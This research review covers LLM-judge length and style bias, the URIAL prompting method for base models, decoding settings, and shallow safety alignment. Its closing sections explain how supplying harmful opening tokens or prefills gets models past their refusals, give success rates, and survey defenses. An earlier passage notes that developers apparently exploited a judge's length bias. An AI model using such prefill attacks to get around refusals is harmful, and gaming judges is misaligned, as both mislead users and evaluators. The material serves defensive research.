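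$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. It receives the sum of three terms:

- **Model:** $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the general difference in quality between the two models.
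- **Length:** $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers. The formula divides the difference in their lengths by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the difference varies across questions. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so that extra words matter less and less as the difference grows. The weight $\phi_{m,b}$ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model.
- **Question:** $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the question for the reference model, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how differently the two models respond to difficulty.

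After fitting these numbers to the judge's verdicts, they set the length term to zero and averaged over all the questions:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = 100 \cdot E_x\left[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\right]$$

Suppose the model term is −0.2, the length term is +0.4 and the question term is zero. The sum is +0.2, which gives a win rate of 55%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.2, which gives 45%. The model seemed slightly better than the reference only because its answers were longer.

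The correction worked better for some models than for others:

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |

Correcting for length almost eliminated the score difference between Mixtral's concise and detailed answers, but only reduced Claude 2.1's from about 15 points to 12. The correction may have left some of the length bias in place, or Claude's concise answers may really have been worse than its detailed ones.

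The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were fairly short, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Several open models with long answers did worse, which fits a suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's length bias. Soumik still counted AlpacaEval among the major benchmarks in 2026.

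The method works poorly when a model's answers are nearly all longer or nearly all shorter than the reference model's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating how length affects a model's win rate requires both long and short answers from that model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for both. Without them, the formula has to extrapolate how the model would do at lengths it rarely produces.

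Dubois and colleagues showed a related weakness by cutting GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that were good and about as long as the reference model's. The formula attributed the failures to the answers' short length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty that keeps the length weight small, which lowered the win rate to 12.2% and barely changed normal models' scores.

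### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The AlpacaEval correction covers only length, though Dubois and colleagues note that one could add terms for other biases. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses several such terms. On this website, people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Arena ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each one a strength β and treats the probability that A beats B as logistic(β_A − β_B).

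LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran the site, adds a term for each of four style features:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

Here $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature *k* in A's answer, where the features are length in tokens, headers, bold text and lists. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Normalizing puts the features on a common scale. The weight $w_k$ measures how much voters favor feature *k*.

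LMSYS estimated the strengths and weights together, so β reflects how well a model does apart from these features. The weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If answers from two equally strong models differ by one unit in length, the longer one has a 56% chance of winning. With a one-unit difference in lists instead, the answer with more lists has only a 51% chance.

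When LMSYS left length out of the model, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Much of the measured preference for lists was apparently a preference for the longer answers that contain them. Restyled exemplars can cause the same confusion because they usually add both lists and length.

Style control left the top model in place but moved many others. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

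Arena was still developing the method in 2026. In May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it added terms for two more biases it had found in one kind of vote. One favored the model on the left, and the other models from the same organization as those in earlier turns of the conversation. In August 2025, it had switched its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry model because style had different effects there.

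Arena still maintained a style-controlled table for ordinary text in 2026. A staff member added a recent Gemini model to the table after andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that it was missing. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, describes the style weights as fairly stable over time. Scale AI uses a similar method for its leaderboard, with terms for length, markdown and loading time.

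### When length and structure help the reader

A preference for longer or more structured answers isn't always a mistake. Dubois and colleagues explain that AlpacaEval originally had no length correction because people had shown similar biases in the data. They added one after it became clear that developers could exploit the judge's biases more than they probably could people's. Arena's voters are people, so the weight for length measures human taste. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* also found that users strongly prefer certain lengths and formatting. If a developer wants to know which answers users will like, the score should reflect these preferences.

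Longer answers sometimes also contain more information. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, each of the five judges preferred the complete version in 88% to 100% of cases. This was the correct choice, because the shorter version lacked part of the answer.

A statistical correction for length can't easily separate length that comes from useful explanation from padding. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which could make an answer both longer and better. The correction's length term would then absorb some of the benefit, and the model would get too little credit for its reasoning.

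A more reasonable test of a judge is whether it favors length or formatting more than people do. The results for length are mixed. Changing the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers strongly affected AlpacaEval's judge in 2024, but Du and colleagues found that some judges favored length more than people did and others less, and the 2026 judges penalized padding. The gap is clearer for formatting: four of Soumik's five judges chose markdown much more often than people did, and formatting had little influence on Arena's voters once LMSYS had accounted for length. With recent judges, lists and bold text therefore seem more likely than length to produce a misleading score.

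*Style Outweighs Substance* compared the preferences of LLM judges with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation. A judge can therefore agree fairly well with people about which answer is nicer to read and still be a poor guide to other qualities.

### What the corrections imply for URIAL and RIDE

Lin and colleagues' main results for URIAL, and Hua and colleagues' for RIDE, are raw scores from 1 to 5 for single answers. Both corrections were designed for choices between two answers, so one can't apply them directly. But one could add a length term to a model of the scores:

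$$\text{score}_{p,x} = \alpha_p + \phi\,\ell_{p,x} + \gamma_x + \varepsilon$$

Here $\ell_{p,x}$ is the length of the answer that prompt *p* produces for question *x*, φ is the effect of length, $\gamma_x$ allows for questions on which every prompt scores high or low, and ε is random variation. If $\alpha_p$, the effect of the prompt apart from length, were still higher for URIAL than for plain exemplars, length alone could not explain URIAL's lead.

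This would be hard to estimate for those two prompts. On average, URIAL's answers were more than twice as long as those with plain exemplars, so there may be few answers of similar length to compare. The correction would then have the problem that *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* describes.

Even a good estimate would measure something narrower than whether URIAL helps the user. URIAL's example answers are longer partly because they contain explanations, so setting the length term to zero would remove the benefit of these explanations as well as the reward for padding. If the judge has a length bias, the raw gain is probably too high, but the corrected gain could be too low.

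Length bias is unlikely to explain some of the published comparisons, even when scores aren't corrected for length. Plain exemplars nearly halved the length of Llama-2-7B's answers compared with a bare template, and the score still rose. Much of URIAL's lead over retrieved exemplars came from safety, and extra length shouldn't make a harmful answer acceptable.

The change in scores from plain exemplars to URIAL is the most open to doubt, because URIAL added both length and lists. GPT-4 gave most of those scores, and a closely related judge was very sensitive to length in Dubois and colleagues' experiment.

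Format bias should matter less when Hua and colleagues compare RIDE with URIAL, because both prompts contain numbered lists. Length is a bigger worry for Mistral-7B, whose answers grew much longer with RIDE's factual-only prompt. But the judge was GPT-4o, which had the weakest biases of the five judges in Soumik's study, so length is less likely to explain Mistral's whole gain. However, Soumik tested choices between two answers, and a judge's biases may differ when it scores one answer at a time.

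Neither correction has a term for a friendly tone, so any reward for an opener like "Hello!" would remain in the score. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extension of style control that counts emojis and rates each answer's sentiment from very negative to very positive. LMArena cautions that a positive tone may go together with real quality, so this estimate would have the same weakness as the one for length. Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone still changed the verdicts of judges from 2026, although the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear.

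An experiment would answer the question more directly than a statistical correction. Soumik recommends putting all answers into the same format before judging, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers. One could therefore ask for answers of about the same length with URIAL and with plain exemplars, remove the markdown, and have the judge score them again. If URIAL kept its lead, neither length bias nor a preference for markdown could explain it.

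## Retesting on other models and with mismatched answers

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on three base models, with a benchmark they had built. Zhao and colleagues compared nine base models using URIAL with their tuned versions on MT-Bench, in which every question has a follow-up. Every base model had a lower average score than its tuned version. Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 when tuned. The base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use for research, scored 6.50 with URIAL, and the tuned version scored 8.99.

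The table splits six of the comparisons by turn:

| Base model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

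Across all nine models, URIAL trailed by an average of 0.84 points in the first turn and 2.04 in the second. It was ahead only in the first turn on Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which were in the original study. Most of the URIAL scores came from AI2's own code repository, so a mistake at EPFL is unlikely to explain the gap.

Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the first-turn score with URIAL rose by only 0.10, while the tuned version's rose by 1.59. These results suggest the opposite of what Lin and colleagues had suggested, that tuning might matter less when the base model is strong. URIAL's early wins may therefore be partly because the tuned models it was compared with were weak. Hua and colleagues also found that a base model with their restyled exemplars could beat its tuned version, but that tuned version was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, one of the two that URIAL had beaten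 in the first turn.

On Llama-3-70B, the gap was about 3.5 points in math, coding and extracting information from a text, but only about 1 point in explaining science and technology. An assistant's style seems to help less when the answer has to be exact.

### Decoding settings

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and software uses the scores to pick one. The decoding settings control this choice. Temperature, which *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) describes as controlling the "softness" of the probabilities, is the *T* in

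$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token *i* and $p_i$ is its probability. If there are two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Another setting, top-p, restricts the choice to the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of *p*.

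A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that the model has already used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula, with a penalty θ that is typically between 1.1 and 1.3:

$$z'_i = \begin{cases} z_i/\theta & \text{if } z_i > 0 \\ z_i\,\theta & \text{if } z_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a word that the model has already used scores 4.0 and a new word scores 3.6. With a penalty of 1.15, the used word's score falls to 3.48, and greedy decoding picks the new word.

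Base models need such settings more than tuned models do. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) found that with greedy decoding, base models repeated themselves a lot in open-ended text, and tuned models did so much less. Random sampling avoids some loops but sometimes picks a poor token, and a base model usually has more plausible tokens to choose from. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and removed the top-p limit, the base model Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5% correct on science and math questions, while its tuned version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

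URIAL's evaluation on MT-Bench used a temperature of 0, no top-p limit and a repetition penalty of 1.15, whereas MT-Bench normally varies the temperature by topic and has no repetition penalty. Zhao and colleagues found that, with URIAL's settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 in the first turn without exemplars and 7.00 with URIAL. When they varied the temperature and top-p, the base model's score without exemplars depended strongly on the settings, especially the temperature. With URIAL, only the most random setting lowered the score much, and the tuned model scored about the same with every setting.

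They conclude that decoding is a crucial and overlooked part of URIAL's success. That is a fair criticism of comparisons between base and tuned models. Lin and colleagues disclosed their settings, including a repetition penalty of 1.1 for base models, but didn't test how much the settings helped. However, they used the same settings for every base-model prompt, so decoding alone can't explain why URIAL beat the bare template and the plain exemplars.

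Base models without exemplars also look weaker on AlpacaEval 2.0. After correction for length, Mistral-7B-v0.2 won 2.9% of comparisons without exemplars and 8.2% with URIAL, while Llama-3.1-8B won 3.0% and 7.3%. Good settings can apparently get a base model to write a passable answer, but exemplars still improve its answers noticeably.

### Questions with the wrong answers

If exemplars mostly show a way of answering, they might work without the questions, or even with the wrong answers. Earlier research on classification had found that examples with random labels worked almost as well as correct ones. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test with the later URIAL prompt, whose exemplars are about renewable energy, a grade-school math problem and frying a turkey. They tried removing the questions or the answers, and they mismatched them in several ways:

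- **Shifted answers:** each question gets the answer to another exemplar. The renewable-energy question might come before the solution to the math problem.
- **Same category:** each question gets a random answer to a different question of the same kind, such as another coding question.
- **Other categories:** each question gets a random answer to a different kind of question.

They then repeated the test with three more exemplars, which they had selected by a search. These are the first-turn scores:

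| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three exemplars | Llama-3.1-8B, three exemplars | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six exemplars | Llama-3.1-8B, six exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Shifted answers | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
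| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

With three exemplars, the answers alone did almost as well as the correct pairs. Hewitt and colleagues similarly found that training a base model on answers without questions can teach it to follow instructions. In both cases, the model mainly needs examples of what an answer looks like.

Questions without answers scored worse than no exemplars. One likely reason is that a list of questions is more likely to continue with another question. Given the same prompt, the tuned Mistral model instead sometimes answered every question in the list, and its score fell from 7.92 to 4.29. Even the correct URIAL exemplars lowered its score, to 7.58.

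The results for random answers suggest that the style has to suit the kind of question. With three exemplars, answers from other categories scored more than two points lower than answers from the same category. For example, a solution to a math problem shows a model little about how to write a travel blog post, even if both begin with a friendly greeting.

But random answers from the same category did no better than an empty prompt, even though their style was suitable. Perhaps the mismatched pairs also taught the model to ignore the question. Answers from another category did more harm, but part of this could be because they are usually more obviously irrelevant, rather than because of their style. A cleaner test would use only correct answers, with some written in an unsuitable style.

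With six exemplars, correct pairs beat answers alone more clearly, by 0.41 points for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama. However, the search had picked the extra exemplars because they raised MT-Bench scores as correct pairs, which makes the comparison less fair. Among the mismatched answers, Mistral did worst with those from other categories and Llama did worst with shifted ones, so the size of each drop may depend on which answers happened to be in the prompt.

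### Follow-up questions

URIAL's three exemplars each contain a single question and answer. Zhao and colleagues tested every subset of them on Mistral-7B-v0.2, with and without the preamble's rules. The rules made little difference. Adding exemplars generally raised the first-turn score but lowered the second-turn score.

They suspect the model keeps answering in the style of the examples instead of adapting to the conversation. MT-Bench's follow-ups often ask for a change to the previous answer, and none of the examples shows how to make one.

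They therefore had GPT-4o extend the exemplars with a follow-up question and a second answer. They also tried adding three two-turn conversations to the original URIAL prompt, with labels that separated these from the single-turn exemplars. The second-turn scores were:

| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.68 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| URIAL with two-turn exemplars | 5.68 | 6.44 |
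| URIAL plus three labeled two-turn conversations | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| Tuned model | 7.21 | 7.73 |

The best of these prompts closed about half of the second-turn gap to the tuned models. Adding six conversations instead of three lowered the scores. URIAL's weakness in conversation therefore comes partly from the lack of follow-ups in its examples, but adding a few doesn't fully fix it.

### More exemplars and selected exemplars

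Newer base models can read much longer prompts, so Zhao and colleagues tried up to 50 exemplars on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and up to 250 on Llama-3.1-8B. They drew the exemplars at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers that its developers generated with GPT-4-Turbo by combining skills such as "digital proficiency" and "developing training programs". First-turn scores rose until about 20 or 30 exemplars, then leveled off. Second-turn scores kept falling, eventually below those of the base model without a prompt.

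They conjecture that a model can pick up a response style from the prompt but gets too weak a signal to benefit from many more examples. Classification, by contrast, can benefit from many more. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026), the base version of Llama-3.1-8B sorted bank customers' requests into categories. It did little better than guessing with one to five examples per category, and was still improving between 50 and 70. One plausible reason is that each added example shows more about the boundaries between categories, while a few answers are enough to show a style.

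Three random SkillMix exemplars matched URIAL on MT-Bench with Mistral and beat it with Llama. On AlpacaEval 2.0 they won 12.5% and 11.6% of comparisons, compared with URIAL's 8.2% and 7.3%. The two SkillMix answers printed in the paper have headings, lists and a lot of detail, but neither greets the user or offers to help. If they are typical, a warm opener isn't necessary for a good score. However, a GPT-4 model judged MT-Bench, and it may have given higher scores to answers in the style of GPT-4-Turbo.

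The quality of the exemplars also mattered. Three random exemplars from Evol-Instruct, an older dataset, did worse than URIAL in the first turn.

Zhao and colleagues used a greedy search to find better exemplars. They tried adding each of 100 SkillMix exemplars to URIAL separately, kept the one that gave the highest MT-Bench score as the fourth, then looked for a fifth and a sixth in the same way without reconsidering earlier choices. One extra exemplar raised Llama's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61, and two more raised it to 7.81. Mistral's score rose from 7.00 to 7.52 with one extra exemplar and didn't improve after that.

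The search used the same questions as the final test, so the prompts may be partly overfitted to MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral won 8.6% of comparisons with all six exemplars, barely more than with URIAL alone and much less than with three random SkillMix exemplars. A similar set of exemplars, chosen for Mistral from Evol-Instruct, gave mixed results on other base models. The best exemplars seem to depend on both the model and the test.

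### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

The models compared with URIAL had usually been trained on far more data than its three exemplars. For a fairer comparison, Zhao and colleagues used SkillMix examples either in a prompt or as training data for supervised fine-tuning.

On Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning had almost the same first-turn scores with up to 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. On Llama, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match prompting's best score. Prompting with a few good examples can therefore be very efficient for single questions.

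In the second turn, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting on both models. Its scores rose with more data, even though none of the training examples included a follow-up. The fine-tuned models learned something from single answers that carried over to conversations, whereas the prompted models seemed to copy the single-answer format.

URIAL substantially changed Mistral's next-token probabilities only for the first few tokens of an answer, while fine-tuning on three examples caused a larger, longer-lasting change. Like the token-shift method, this test is limited because the models only continued SkillMix answers that were already under way.

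### Later base models

MT-Bench is not the only benchmark on which URIAL now trails. Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, used URIAL's 2023 prompt and just-eval-instruct, the benchmark from the original study, to test newer and smaller models. These are the English averages for the five aspects other than safety:

| Base model | Bare question | URIAL | Tuned model |
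|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

URIAL produced about a third of the improvement that tuning did on the two Llama models, and 80% on EuroLLM-1.7B. It may have come closer to tuning on EuroLLM because the tuned EuroLLM had only supervised fine-tuning, while the tuned Llama models were also trained on human preferences. However, the models differ in other ways too.

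URIAL raised Llama-3.1-8B's safety score in English from 1.95 to 4.79, close to the tuned model's 4.93. With translated prompts, the model scored 4.88 in French but only 3.69 in Spanish. The smaller models sometimes repeated themselves endlessly despite a repetition penalty of 1.1. This happened in 1.3% of Llama-3.2-1B's answers with URIAL and 3.7% of EuroLLM-1.7B's, compared with 0.1% and 0.4% for the tuned versions. But URIAL also reduced how often Llama-3.2-1B output unrelated computer code, from 19% of the time with a bare question to 0.2%.

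Vergara-Browne and colleagues got their modest gains by prompting more recent base models, SmolLM3 and Olmo3. But their version of URIAL described the task and then gave examples from that task's own data, without URIAL's restyled answers. Their results therefore show how much a short prompt can improve a newer base model, but not whether greetings, lists and closing reminders still help.

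## Affirmative openers as a cue to help and a weak point for safety

An affirmative opener such as URIAL's "Hello! Absolutely" adds no facts to an answer, but every later word depends on it. The URIAL and RIDE experiments never tested openers separately. Research on refusals has tested opening words much more directly, because whether a model refuses depends heavily on how its answer begins.

### How an opener makes an answer more likely

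A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. The probability of an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ to a question *q* is therefore a product:

$$p(a \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

The first token affects every later factor, while the last token affects none.

As an invented example, suppose that a base model has a 20% chance of answering a bare question and an 80% chance of continuing with something else, such as more questions. Suppose also that "Thank you for asking!" begins one in 100 answers but only one in 10,000 of the other texts. Once those words are in place, the probability that an answer follows is

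$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.01}{0.2 \times 0.01 + 0.8 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.96$$

An affirmative opener doesn't identify the topic, but it helps prompt an answer because it's much rarer in other kinds of text than in answers. This fits Lin and colleagues' observation that an untuned model answered fluently after "Thank you for asking! The". The final "The" probably helps too, since it usually starts a statement rather than a question.

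An opener that accepts the task further narrows what is likely to come next. After "Absolutely, below are some of the most common types", a refusal would be strange and a list is almost inevitable.

In URIAL, the model writes the affirmative opener of the new answer itself. The example answers make such an opener likely, and the opener then makes a full answer likely. Because the opener comes after the user's question, the model can still begin differently when the request is harmful.

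### A refusal depends on its first words too

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied this mechanism with 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a tuned Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

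The researchers then started the base models' answers with phrases like these and let the models continue. The table gives the share of harmful responses:

| Start of the answer | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The tuned versions, which wrote their own openings, gave harmful responses 0% and 2.1% of the time. By this measure, the five words made the base models about as safe as the tuned ones.

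Qi and colleagues also compared the tuned and base models' predictions at each position *k* of a harmful answer *y* to a request *x*:

$$D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment. It means that a tuned model is less likely to refuse once an answer has begun agreeably. As the researchers supplied longer beginnings of harmful answers, the share that the tuned models continued harmfully rose from near zero to over 50%.

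"Shallow" describes where in the answer the change occurs, and the change itself may still be complicated. A tuned model has to refuse some requests and answer others, and its first few tokens have to reflect that distinction. A base model that always starts with "I apologize, but I cannot" would also refuse to give a cake recipe. Because the researchers chose the opening in the base-model experiment, it shows that a base model can continue a refusal but doesn't test whether it would refuse the right requests.

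A base model with URIAL probably has the same weakness. It has no dedicated safety training, and Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL substantially changed a model's predictions only for the first few tokens. URIAL's high safety scores come from answers the model began itself, so they may not carry over to answers someone else began.

### Why safety training stays near the start

Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, because it would be unnatural to write some harmful instructions and then stop. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. It scores answers that the model writes itself, and a model that has learned to refuse immediately almost never writes a harmful passage that could lower its score.

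They illustrate this with an extreme case. If *h* is a harmful answer and $h_1$ is its first token, then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can reduce the product to 0 by eliminating the first factor, even if the second stays at 1. The model would then look safe in ordinary tests, but one different token would produce the whole harmful answer.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on a model's tendency to continue a text as it began. They gave two Llama base models 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the probability the models assigned to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and stayed higher. A base model can therefore already continue a refusal fairly well, so training has little to correct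 in the later tokens.

Lyu and colleagues formalize this with a bound. If the base model gives the correct next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta\| < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

The left side measures how strongly the model's predictions at that position respond to small changes in its weights, and *C* is a constant. As the model approaches certainty, this response shrinks toward zero, and so does the effect of training. But ordinary language offers many ways to say the same thing, so a probability of around 0.5 is already high, and at 0.5 the bound no longer restricts anything. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption, so the mathematics illustrates the idea but doesn't prove it for real models.

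*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, which does not depend on what the examples contain. It argues that early tokens get the strongest training signal because all later predictions depend on them. If that is right, better examples would help, but the signal for later tokens might still be too weak.

### Training models to return to a refusal

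The first remedy from Qi and colleagues fills the gap in the data. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\, E\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, E\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term trains the model to write the refusal *r* after the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer *h*. Half the time *k* was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests *x′* with the model's own earlier answers *y′* to preserve its normal behavior. The researchers used 256 harmful requests and set α to 0.2.

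Before this training, the model continued harmfully in 42% to 57% of cases when its answer already contained 5 to 40 harmful tokens. Afterward, it did so in 3% to 5%. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training helped less against attacks that change the user's prompt, whose success rate on the same 330 instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

The protection weakens as the harmful beginning gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave 500-token harmful beginnings to a Gemma-2-9B model that had received this kind of training. It refused 47% to 61% of the time across four sets of harmful requests, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the ordinary tuned model. The training did not make it overcautious. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous, it refused 12.8% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary model.

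Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no retraining. At intervals, for example every 100 tokens, software copies the unfinished answer and adds to the copy the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the answer continues. When an answer began with 100 harmful tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time. With the added marker, it refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens.

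One can think of the marker as a second chance for the model to write an opening. The model also seems to have the information it needs by then. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on several models' activations at the inserted marker, and it distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. A model can therefore represent an answer as harmful and still continue it. Stopping the answer whenever the classifier detected harm worked almost every time and rarely interrupted answers to ordinary requests.

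Other researchers have changed the training itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training suppresses each token of an unsafe response:

$$\delta(t) = \log \frac{p_0(t)}{p_1(t)}$$

Here $p_0(t)$ and $p_1(t)$ are the probabilities of the unsafe token at position *t* without and with safety training. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average δ was 3.3 with the baseline training and 9.0 with a staged curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, the baseline made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and the curriculum made it about 8,000 times less likely.

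*ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the safety step near the start, but replaces the stock refusal phrase with an explicit assessment and a decision that controls the reply. Most of the difference between the trained and untrained models then appears in the assessment and around the decision. This suggests that an early decision is more vulnerable when it consists of a few standard words that a different opening can easily replace, and that deciding early isn't a weakness in itself.

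### Protecting the first words in later fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant for their own purposes, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the first few tokens most. They therefore designed a method that limits how far these tokens can move. It multiplies the normal training signal for each token by a weight:

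$$w_t = 2\sigma\Big(\beta_t\big[\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original assistant and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being fine-tuned. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the model gives the token a higher probability than the original did. A larger $\beta_t$ makes the weight fall faster. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

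Suppose fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 10% to 50%. If it is the third token, its weight is about 0.08, so further training barely changes its probability. If it is the thirtieth, its weight is still 0.92.

These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful responses 1.5% of the time before fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning task | Harmful, normal training | Harmful, limited training | Task score, normal | Task score, limited |
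|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Grade-school math | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The limit prevented most of the damage with little loss of performance, except in math, where the model's score fell by 4.3 points. A Gemma model's math score didn't fall, so this loss may depend on the model. Even after training on deliberately harmful data, Llama gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time with the limit, compared with 88.9% without it. But the limit only helps when the developer controls the fine-tuning, because anyone who trains a downloaded model can leave it out.

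### Who may write the start of an answer

Some developers have let users write the first words of an answer and have the model continue. Anthropic's older guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this for keeping Claude in character during roleplay and for controlling the output format. For example, starting the answer with an opening brace makes the model output structured data without an introduction.

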